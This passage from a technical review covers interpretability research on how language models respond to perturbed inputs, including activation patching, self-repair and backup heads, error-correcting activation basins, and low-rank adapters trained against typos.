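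$$\delta_b = (1+q)\,\delta_a + r,$$

and since the two parts are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$G^2 = (1+q)^2 + \rho^2.$$

The direction of $r$ does not appear in this formula, but it can decide the answer. Suppose the incoming difference is (2, 0), with $q = -0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$. The part along the incoming difference shrinks to (1, 0). The perpendicular part has length 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it is either (0, 1) or (0, −1). The outgoing difference is therefore (1, 1) or (1, −1). Both have length 1.41, so the gain is 0.71 in either case.

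Suppose the readout is (0, 3) and the clean margin is 2. The difference (1, 1) raises the margin by 3, to 5, and leaves the answer unchanged, while the difference (1, −1) lowers it by 3, to −1, and flips the answer. The three-number predictor would assign both cases the same risk. In a real model, the perpendicular part of the difference can point in thousands of independent directions.

In Qwen's layers 52 to 54, most of the extra growth in failed rewrites was across the incoming difference. For 54 questions with both failed and successful rewrites, $G^2$ averaged 0.44 higher for the failures and $\rho^2$ averaged 0.38 higher. In layers 54 to 56, $\rho^2$ was slightly lower for failures, so the pattern does not build steadily towards the output.

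Adding the projection of $\delta_b$ onto the margin's gradient to the three numbers, which takes the readout into account, raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.974 to 1.000 in a ReClor run with 14 failures. Computing this projection requires the clean question and the correct answer, so it can help explain failures but could not be used to predict them while the model is in use.

### Restoring the clean state in steps

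Prediction does not show that the late difference causes the failures. To test this, the team used a graded form of activation patching on 187 failed rewrites. They replaced the last prompt token's state after Qwen's layer 54 with

$$h^{(\alpha)} = h_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{rewrite}} - h_{\text{clean}}),$$

so that $\alpha$ is the share of the difference that remains.

| Difference remaining | Average rise in margin | Failures rescued |
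|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.11 | 17.6% |
| 50% | 2.27 | 51.3% |
| 25% | 3.48 | 69.0% |
| 0% | 4.79 | 80.7% |

Enlarging the difference by half in rewrites that Qwen had answered correctly made 9.6% of them fail.

The high rescue rate is partly built into the test because, as in causal tracing, the same patch after the last layer would rescue every failure. The 19.3% of failures that the patch did not rescue are more informative. In those cases, the last ten layers still brought in enough information from the unrestored positions to keep the answer wrong. Other positions matter even over two layers. When the team exchanged only the last token's state at layer 52 and let Qwen continue, the difference at layer 54 differed from the natural one by 48% of its size on average.

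To compare layers, the team applied a correction of the same absolute length at six depths, on 72 failures:

| Layer | 40 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in margin | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.155 | 0.269 | 0.465 | 0.417 |
| Share of the difference removed | 50% | 33.9% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.6% | 8.9% |

The effect peaks at layer 54, which the team takes as evidence against the idea that later layers are always easier to correct. But the peak depends on how we measure the effect. The rise in margin divided by the share of the difference removed increases at every step from layer 40, reaching about 4.0 at layer 54 and 4.7 at layer 56. By this measure, the correction becomes more effective closer to the output.

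### Same size, different direction

Removing half of the difference at layer 54 rescued 51.4% of the same 72 failures. Random updates of equal length rescued 2.78%, and random updates perpendicular to the correction rescued 1.56%, so size alone does not produce the rescue. Random updates are a weak control, though, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given readout.

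Orientation swaps are a harder test. For questions with one failed and one successful rewrite, the team gave each rewrite the other's transverse direction but kept its own $\delta_a$, $q$ and $\rho$, so the gain stayed the same. The controls were random directions rotated by the same angle.

| | Real swap | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Failed rewrites rescued (MMLU, 44 questions) | 75.0% | About 38.6% |
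| Successful rewrites broken (MMLU, 44 questions) | 34.1% | About 1.1% |
| Failed rewrites rescued (ReClor, 7 questions) | 5 of 7 | Not given |
| Successful rewrites broken (ReClor, 7 questions) | 2 of 7 | 1 of 28 |

Random directions rescued far more failures here than in the previous experiment, probably because a swap removes the harmful direction, whereas a random update leaves it in place. They broke almost no successful rewrites, which suggests that harmful directions are rare. These results are the best evidence that direction matters beyond the three numbers, but they cover few questions. Hu and colleagues also took some of the older intervention figures from summaries because they could not reopen the original archives.

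The team could not determine whether the size of the transverse component matters more than that of the parallel component. On 17 MMLU questions, changing the transverse component's size had the larger effect, mainly in failed rewrites. They could not run the comparison on ReClor because the required changes were too small for 16-bit numbers to represent accurately.

In Gemma, they edited the last token's state at layer 38 and let the model compute layer 45 by itself. Replacing the whole state with the clean one rescued only 4 of 24 failures. They then tried corrections borrowed from other questions, expecting these to steer the model back towards its clean state better than artificial ones. For comparison, they reflected each borrowed correction $v$ (a vector of length 1) about the direction $e$ that leads to the clean state:

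$$v_{\text{mirror}} = 2(e\cdot v)\,e - v.$$

The mirror image has the same length as the original and ends equally close to the clean state, but its sideways part points the opposite way. In 38 of 48 cases, it reduced the difference at layer 45 more than the borrowed correction did, the reverse of what the team expected. This smaller internal difference did not lead to more correct answers either. With corrections from other types of rewrite, the originals rescued 5 of 96 failed trials and the mirror images rescued 3 of 96.

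### A direction that works for one question

The team also looked for a single component whose repair would help in general. They restored the clean output of one attention block in Qwen, in layer 53 or 54, for 244 ReClor rewrites. The difference leaving the window shrank by 10.5% on average, but the margin did not clearly improve. Some rewrites make a question easier, and restoring the clean output removes that benefit too. Among correct rewrites, the repair raised the margin for those that had lowered it and reduced it by about as much for those that had raised it.

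They then restricted the claim to failures and fixed the procedure before testing it on 250 new questions. Restoring the attention output in layer 54 rescued 13 of 27 failures, whereas 108 random updates of matched size rescued none. Across all the rewrites, restoring it still had no clear average benefit.

Pushing Qwen towards a particular answer letter explains only a small part of the correction's effect. The team tested this by rotating the options so that the correct answer took each of the four letters in turn. They used 538 rewrites of questions whose original wording Qwen answered correctly in all four orders. Qwen failed on 32 of these rewrites, 28 in one order, three in two and one in three, which makes 37 failures in total. A question's own correction rescued 16 of the 37. Corrections from other questions with the same answer letter worked in 10 of 148 attempts, and random corrections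 never worked.

More rewrites failed in more than one order than the one or so expected by chance, so the failures are not purely random. But whether a rewrite does harm evidently depends on the order of the options as well as on the rewrite's wording. Keeping only questions that Qwen solved in every order also removed those it answered least reliably, which probably made repeated failures rarer.

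The effect of an internal change also depends on the task. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) told models which arrows connected the points A, B and C. They then asked either whether a path led from A through B to C or whether an arrow led directly from A to C. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the same small change to one attention head affected a later head more than twice as much when the question was about the direct arrow, although the facts were the same.

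Across four larger models, this pattern of influence between components changed more with the task than the components' importance for the answer did. However, one of the four components accounted for at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance profile, so the profile's direction could hardly change, which weakens the comparison.

Hu and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave Qwen a hint about the answer and replayed written reasoning that did not mention the hint. Contrary to their prediction, adding the transverse part of the hint's effect to the hidden states did not, on average, make the hinted answer more probable on maths and health questions. The gradient correctly predicted whether the probability would rise or fall for 73 of 82 questions, whereas always guessing a fall would have been right for 55. However, the team chose this measure only after the first prediction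 had failed.

### Changing the angle or the length

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared changes in a hidden state's direction with changes in its length, at equal Euclidean distance. To move a state $h$ by a distance $d$, they either multiplied it by $1 \pm d/\lVert h\rVert$ or rotated it in a random direction by

$$\theta = \arccos\!\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{2\lVert h\rVert^2}\right).$$

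A state of length 20 moves a distance of 5 if it is scaled by 0.75 or 1.25, or rotated by about 14 degrees.

They applied these changes to every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model. They then measured the model's loss on Wikipedia text and how often it preferred sentences with correct subject–verb agreement. Without any change, the loss was 4.1 and the model preferred the correct sentences 89.5% of the time.

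| Distance | Loss increase, length changed | Loss increase, angle changed | Grammar accuracy, length changed | Grammar accuracy, angle changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | Not given | Not given |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

Rotation raised the loss far more than scaling did, as one would expect if normalization removes much of a change in length. The distances were equal at the start, but by the last layer an initial distance of 5 had grown to 124 for rotated states and 39 for scaled ones, so part of the extra loss comes from a larger final difference.

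The grammar result is more puzzling. At a distance of 5, rotation made the model's next-word predictions very poor but hardly affected its choice between two sentences. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes how deep a word sits in the sentence structure, but the correlation is only 0.14, which explains about 2% of the variation. The random choice between stretching and shrinking may be a simpler explanation. If the test stretched one sentence of a pair and shrank the other, accuracy would fall even if length had nothing to do with grammar, because the two sentences would be compared under different conditions. Vardhan and Teja do not mention giving both sentences the same treatment.

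To trace the damage to the loss, they put clean attention outputs, or clean outputs of LayerNorm (Pythia's normalization step), back into the disturbed run:

| Change | Loss increase before repair | Recovered by restoring attention | Recovered by restoring LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 3.61 | 28.4% (1.03) | 13.7% (0.49) |
| Length | 0.68 | 15.2% (0.10) | 29.9% (0.20) |

They conclude that damage from rotation flows mainly through attention and damage from scaling partly through LayerNorm, but about 70% of each remains unexplained. In Pythia-1.4B, restoring attention also recovered more of the damage from rotation (23.8%) than from scaling (2.0%). In OPT-1.3B, it recovered more of the damage from scaling.

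In TinyLlama-1.1B, even the effect on the loss reversed, with scaling doing about five times as much damage as rotation at small distances. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the cause is the model's normalization, RMSNorm, which Llama, Mistral and Qwen models also use. Another possible cause is that TinyLlama's hidden-state vectors are much shorter than Pythia's, so moving them the same distance is a far larger relative change.

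### What a double dissociation establishes

Vardhan and Teja call their results a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain damage. Bullinaria explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that the term applies when one patient does much better on task 1 than on task 2 and another patient does the reverse. Psychologists have often inferred from such cases that separate modules of the mind handle the two tasks.

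A single system can produce a weak form of this pattern. If both tasks draw on one resource in different ways, a mildly impaired patient may do better on task 1 than on task 2, while a badly impaired patient does the reverse. The sign of this weak form is that one patient does worse than the other on both tasks. The repair results resemble it when expressed as loss instead of percentages. Restoring attention and restoring LayerNorm both reduced loss more after rotation (by 1.03 and 0.49, respectively) than after scaling (by 0.10 and 0.20).

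The results for loss and grammar are stronger. Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence* discusses reversed associations, in which two measures move together in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. This could not happen if a single quantity determined both measures and each only rose or only fell as that quantity increased. In Pythia, increasing the distance worsened both loss and grammar, while switching from scaling to rotation worsened loss and improved grammar. A single "amount of damage" therefore can't explain both measures, unless one of them sometimes improves as damage increases.

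Rejecting a single scale is not enough to show that there are two modules. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater points out that one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, although everyone digests both with the same system. Two tasks can share nearly all their machinery and still dissociate because each also relies on one small component of its own, or because only one of them has a back-up when a shared part fails. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* adds that damaging a network with a single mechanism can produce apparent double dissociations that are just the extremes of normal variation.

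In Pythia, the LayerNorm repair includes the attention repair in any layer that both cover. Attention and the MLP read the hidden state only through LayerNorm, so clean LayerNorm outputs also produce clean attention outputs. Yet restoring LayerNorm recovered less than half as much of the damage from rotation as restoring attention did. One explanation is that MLPs counteract some of the damage when they receive the rotated state, and that clean inputs prevent them from doing so.

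The absence of a double dissociation is inconclusive too. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, switching off the neurons most closely tied to either of two tasks produced no double dissociation (a score of 0.00), but switching off learned combinations of neurons in the same network produced a clear one (0.47).

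## Repair by the network itself

Deleting a component can give a poor idea of what it does, because later layers respond to the loss. Researchers call this response self-repair when it offsets some of the damage, and they measure it by comparing two effects. An attention head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the correct token's logit through the residual stream, with every other component held at its normal output. The total effect of removing the head also includes the responses of all later components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

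$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose removing a head takes away a direct contribution of 2 logits, but the correct token's logit falls by only 0.5. Self-repair is then −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 logits, so the later parts of the network made up 75% of the loss.

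### Compensation or erasure

Two quite different networks can produce that 75%. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate them with a toy model,

$$y = x + f(x, u),$$

where $u$ is the input, $x$ is a component that normally equals $u$, and $f$ is the response of a later component. Deleting the first component sets $x$ to 0. In a network that compensates, $f$ is 0 while $x = u$ and becomes $u$ otherwise, so the output is always $u$. In a network that erases, $f = -x$ and the output is always 0. The deletion has no total effect in either case, but in the second network the component never influenced the output in the first place.

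Partial versions of both networks fit the example of the head:

| | Head | Later parts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation, intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Compensation, head removed | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Erasure, intact | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Erasure, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logit falls by 0.5 in both networks, and the formula gives 75% self-repair for both. But only the first network replaces any of the lost contribution, while the later parts of the second just stop subtracting from the logit.

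### The Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small. When they removed the heads that normally copy the right name, "backup" heads took over. McGrath and colleagues then looked for self-repair in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the attention or MLP output of one layer at a time with the same component's output on other prompts.

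Deleting a layer's output should lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token by at least the layer's direct effect, since the deletion can also disrupt later components that rely on that output. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller. When the team removed the attention output of layer 18, for example, attention in layer 20 raised the token's logit more than it had before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the token's logit, also lowered it less.

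Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. This figure includes both compensation and reduced erasure, in proportions that change with depth. At layer 23, where the size of the loss best predicted the later response (explaining 92% of its variance), nearly all of the response came from MLPs that had stopped erasing. So where self-repair in Chinchilla is most predictable, it looks more like the second network in the table than the first.

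An early theory was that GPT-2 compensates for missing parts because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Chinchilla also compensates but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favor networks that can work without them, but they call this a conjecture.

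### Partial, noisy and sometimes excessive

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. For many heads in the later layers, the components that followed made up for part of the removed head's contribution, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens they more than made up for it, so the model did better without the head.

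Even heads in Pythia-1B's last layer showed some self-repair, although no attention or MLP comes after them. The only thing left to respond is the final normalization. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the scaling factor falls from $S$ to $S'$, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

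If the correct logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The formula counts this as 38% self-repair, though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. In models with RMSNorm, this kind of repair also can't restore a correct answer, because it scales all the logits by the same factor.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They measured this only on the 2% of tokens where each head matters most, capped each token's value between 0 and 100%, and advise treating the result as a rough indication. They also describe it as up to 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair equals 75% of the direct effect, then 30% of the direct effect is 40% of self-repair.

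Another part of the repair comes from a small number of MLP neurons that normally erase the head's contribution and erase less when that contribution is removed. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Selecting the most helpful neurons after measuring their effects also exaggerates their share of the repair, because many other neurons change slightly in both directions and largely cancel out.

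To explain this repair, Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that several heads can do the same job, and the first one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job instead. When they fed backup heads in GPT-2 the hidden state that the usual name-copying heads receive, the backups started copying names too. However, the heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to have backups, so the idea can't apply to every head.

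### Backups and counterweights

*Conditional Co-Ablation* gives a clean example of compensation. A backup head in GPT-2 small normally adds 0.07 to the right name's lead over the wrong one, but adds 0.21 after the primary heads are removed. Released erasure can't explain the increase, because the head's contribution was already positive.

Both kinds of response can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew, while copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a token that earlier components already favour, gradually stopped suppressing. A second test kept the retrieval heads but blocked their direct input to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads responded, but the backup heads hardly did. The two responses seem to depend on different routes through the network.

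Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a single explanation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the team varied their signal with a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value it would have for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the verdict, and found that it followed a straight line:

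$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A component with a negative slope is a counterweight. For example, if $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$, the component subtracts 0.5 from the margin when the signal is normal and adds 1 when the signal is gone. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two further doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

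This is good evidence against a switch that turns components on only after a deletion, since a switch would give a flat line followed by a jump. It does not show whether the components compensate for the lost signal or stop erasing it. In the example, the contribution rises by 1.5 when the signal disappears, with 0.5 coming from the end of opposition and 1 from new support. The backup head in GPT-2 would apparently also count as a counterweight, although it supported the right name all along. The high share of counterweights may also be specific to this test, because the team chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

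Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalization, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two percentages have different denominators. Also, altering one neuron's signal probably changes the length of the residual stream less than replacing a whole head's output on the tokens where the head is most active.

### Why deletion understates a component's role

Self-repair can reverse the ranking of components when their importance is measured by deletion. Suppose head A directly contributes 2 logits and head B contributes 0.8. If later components compensate for 75% of the loss of A but none of the loss of B, deleting A reduces the logit by 0.5 and deleting B reduces it by 0.8, so B looks more important. If another head can replace A completely, deletion makes A look irrelevant.

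Rushing and Nanda consider self-repair a less serious problem for studies that only sort components into important and unimportant. A few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if deletion shows only part of their effect. Borderline components could still be misclassified. Researchers can reduce the problem by deleting a component together with its backups, or by holding the final normalization fixed. They can also replace a component's output with its output on other texts instead of with zeros, which change the length of the residual stream most.

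But the direct effect can overstate a component's contribution. If a later component cancels 1.5 of A's 2 logits on every input, A contributes only 0.5 logits to the final prediction. An experimenter has to look at the later components in the intact network to find out whether this happens.

The same caution applies to the layer deletions in GPT-2 and Pythia that left 72 to 95% of top predictions unchanged. Some of those layers may do important work that other layers can take over, but this would not make the models as robust to typos as they are to layer deletion. A backup head can replace a missing one because the information it needs is still in the residual stream. When the input is "twcie", the backup receives the same damaged information as the head it would replace.

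### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

All of these experiments damage the network first. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) looked for correction in intact networks on ordinary text in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They computed the cosine between the updates that each pair of layers adds to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens.

In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to make partly opposing updates, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The cosines between these updates were typically between −0.15 and −0.3, and the lowest were about −0.4. If two updates are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first. Layers further apart mostly had unrelated or reinforcing updates. GPT-2 and Phi models did not show the pattern.

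Chance is unlikely to explain the negative cosines. Cosines between random vectors with 4,096 entries have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, so even −0.1 is six standard deviations from zero. A stricter control paired the updates of neighbouring layers at different tokens, which keeps each layer's preferred directions. This raised the standard deviation to 0.033, but −0.1 was still three standard deviations away. The architecture alone doesn't produce the pattern either, since OLMo 7B lacked it after 5% of its training and began to show it at 21%.

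To check that the second layer responds to the first, the team changed the size of the first layer's update in the second layer's input. In Llama 3.1 8B, the second layer opposed larger updates more strongly, roughly in proportion to their size. When the team removed the update, some layers restored part of it, which resembles the Hydra effect.

The correction is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues computed the Jacobian $J$ of the second layer's update and the eigenvalues of $\tfrac12(J + J^{\top})$. For a small disturbance along an eigenvector, the eigenvalue equals the longitudinal coefficient $q$, the share of the disturbance that the layer adds along the disturbance's original direction. At −1 the layer cancels the disturbance in that direction, and at 0.5 it increases the disturbance by half. Along the 50 strongest directions of the first layer's update, the eigenvalues clustered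 around −1 and 0.5. For neighbouring layers that did not oppose each other, they clustered around 0.

Those 50 directions cover only a little over 15% of the update's variance, so they leave much of the interaction undescribed. Even where an eigenvalue is −1, the layer may have turned the disturbance into a different direction instead of removing it.

The team suggests that one layer produces several possible readings of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context. In "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the last group of digits, and the next layer would remove the wrong ones. Corrections were indeed most common at numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, but the team did not test the idea directly.

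Opposition between neighbours does not explain which models suppress the effects of typos. Phi-3.5 had the clearest spike-and-suppress profile in the measurements by Labiosa and colleagues, but Phi models lack this opposition. Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 have it. However, the divergence caused by typos grows towards the output in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

### Filtering noise between features

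The theory of computation in superposition, where a network computes with more features than it has dimensions, makes a more specific prediction about error correction. Such a network has to suppress interference between features while letting real features through, so it should respond more strongly to a disturbance along one feature than to an equally large disturbance that mixes several.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by measuring the edges of activation plateaus, the regions where a disturbance barely changes later activations. They rotated a hidden state towards one direction, then another, then mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the later response crossed a threshold. They model the response to a disturbance $v$ as

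$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p\Big),$$

where $F$ is an unspecified function of a single number, the $f_i$ are feature directions and the $w_i$ are their sensitivities. The exponent $p$ determines how the network treats mixtures. For perpendicular features with equal sensitivities of 1, the sum inside $F$ for a disturbance of length 1 is:

| Disturbance | $p = 2$ | $p = 2.3$ | $p = 3$ |
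|---|---|---|---|
| Along one feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Split equally between two | 1 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Split equally among 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

At $p = 2$, the network cannot distinguish one clear feature from the same amount of noise spread over 100. When there are more features than dimensions, the sum also cannot single out every feature, because it equals $v^{\top}Av$ for some matrix $A$ that has only as many independent directions as the hidden state has dimensions. An exponent above 2 removes this limit.

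The true features of a language model are unknown, so the researchers used candidates. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The other candidates came from a sparse autoencoder and from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with large effects on later layers. For Gemma-2-9B they found:

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval |
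|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The median exponent $p$ for contrastive directions was 2.30, and their exponents were also above 2 in five other models. Gradually rotating these directions towards random ones lowered $p$ from about 2.4 to 2.0.

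The effect is consistent but small. At $p = 2.3$, a perturbation along an equal mixture of two features has to be only about 5% larger than one along a single feature to leave the plateau. The true exponent could be higher if the candidates only roughly match the model's features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the features themselves and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

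An exponent above 2 shows that the network treats some directions specially, but not that it does so to correct errors. It also isn't a reliable sign of a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with a high $p$ found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Basins around natural states

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* describes the same robustness on a larger scale. It moves hidden states of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models around a circle and measures how fast the output of later layers changes. Between two states from real text, the output changes slowly near each state and quickly in between. The slow regions are basins, where nearby states become more alike relative to those on the boundary.

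The comparison used synthetic states with the same average statistics as real ones, either drawn from a Gaussian with matching mean and covariance or made by shuffling entries between real states. Pairs of synthetic states mostly shared one basin, with no fast region between them. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to nearly 1.

Natural states usually grow moderately in length from layer to layer, whereas synthetic states often shrank at first and then approached the natural growth rate over later layers. The team takes this as a sign that the network moves synthetic states towards more natural regions. Length is rather indirect evidence, because a state can grow at a normal rate without representing anything sensible. The team ran many of the tests with no context except a start token, to isolate the MLPs, so these tests show little about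 what attention contributes.

### One mechanism or several?

GPT-2 has backup heads and activation plateaus, but its neighbouring layers do not systematically oppose each other. Immediate correction therefore can't produce the backup heads or the plateaus, at least in GPT-2. Normalization is a separate source of self-repair, since it works even when no attention or MLP follows.

MLPs may be a common element in these forms of repair. Freezing them removed the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, and they did most of the late compensation in Chinchilla. Patrawala and colleagues found that MLP updates oppose those of both the preceding attention and the preceding MLP. But an MLP can use different neurons to reduce an overconfident prediction, reject a wrong reading and filter out interference. The evidence so far fits several mechanisms better than one, even if many of them respond to a lost signal in the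 proportional way that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

### A typical state can still be the wrong one

A network can pull hidden states back towards familiar values without pulling them towards the right answer. In the basin study, researchers pushed the state of the first token of Llama 3 8B Instruct's reply to a harmless question into the basin for refusals. The model refused, and the states of the following tokens fell into the same basin. Both the original and the steered state were typical of the model, but only the original was right for the question.

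They also steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. On text from a source not used for tuning, a fixed push produced non-Chinese tokens 8.2% of the time. Adjusting each push so that the state landed at the bottom of the next basin lowered this to 6.6%. The basins thus help predict what the model will write, but they also stabilize unwanted states. If "twcie" moves the hidden state into a region that represents some other word, the same process could preserve the error.

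Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied recovery from damaged text. They trained small attention-only networks on clean number sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers. At a fixed corruption rate, the cosine similarity between the corrupted and clean hidden states at the final position predicted whether the network would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.95. In five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, cosine similarity was less informative than a classifier that used the whole hidden state.

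Some of this link is unavoidable, as with divergence in deep layers, because the state at the final position already reflects the coming answer. A classifier that used only the first layer's hidden state avoided this problem and still predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.78, but it may have partly detected which questions were hard.

Garg and Beck also moved the final position's state from its clean value to its corrupted value in steps. A quarter of the way there, the logit had changed about as much as its gradient predicted, whether or not the model eventually answered correctly. At the full distance, the gradient's prediction error was about eight times as large for failures as for successes. One would expect this if failures cross the edge of a basin, although Garg and Beck did not look for basins.

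Training on clean data was enough for the small networks to handle some corruption, but a network can do this without restoring what was corrupted. For example, it can continue "2, 4, 6, 9, 10, 12" with 14 by relying on the other numbers, without working out that the 9 should have been an 8. In the baker problem, only the misspelled word specifies how many loaves the baker sells in the afternoon, so the rest of the problem cannot make up for it.

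## Repair by trained adapters

A frozen model may have no way to connect the fragments of "twcie" with the word "twice", but training can add one. The method that takes the least compute leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter alongside them. Labiosa and colleagues trained adapters at different depths and tested the models on noisy problems, and most of the adapters made the models worse.

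### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a trainable correction to a frozen weight matrix $W^0$. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, write the adapted matrix as

$$W = W^0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

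In Llama-3-8B, the matrix that computes attention queries has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. A rank-4 adapter for it has 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 32,768 trainable weights. The matrix that computes attention values has only 1,024 rows, so its adapter has 20,480 trainable weights. Adapting both matrices in five layers therefore takes 266,240 trainable weights, about 0.003% of the model.

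The low rank also limits the corrections an adapter can make. For an input $x$, the adapter adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$ to the matrix's output. At rank 4, $A$ reduces $x$ to four numbers, which become the weights in a sum of the four columns of $B$. These columns are the same for every input, so the adapter can only correct a misspelling by changing that output along the same four directions.

### A sweep through the layers

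Labiosa and colleagues used adapters with rank 4 and $\alpha = 8$. They trained them on GSM8K problems with added noise, using the solutions to the clean problems as targets. Each adapter covered a window of neighbouring layers, usually five, and they trained it three times with different random seeds. In most models they adapted the query and value matrices. Phi-3.5 combines the query, key and value matrices into one, so they adapted that matrix and the attention output matrix instead.

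The score is the change in accuracy from adding an adapter to the model, measured on 500 noisy problems and averaged over the six types of noise. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Adapted layers | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | Not trained |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
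| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |
| All layers, clean problems | −8.1 | −14.1 | −11.4 |

Adapting the deepest window worked best in all three models, but the gains were tiny. Llama-3's gain of 1.1 points amounts to five or six problems out of 500. The three seeds gave nearly the same result, but they were tested on the same problems, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the adapter would do on others. Adapting all layers did more damage than adapting any single window.

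The worst windows for adapters are in the early middle of the network. Labiosa and colleagues say their diagnostics flag these windows, but this is only partly true. In Phi-3.5, patching works best at layers 1 to 8, but adapters in the two windows covering those layers lose only 1.4 and 0.9 points. The worst window is outside that range, at layers 10 to 14. The worst Qwen window came from a different diagnostic because Qwen2.5-7B had failed the patching gate. The sweep supports the weaker conclusion that an early layer where a clean patch succeeds is not necessarily a good place for an adapter.

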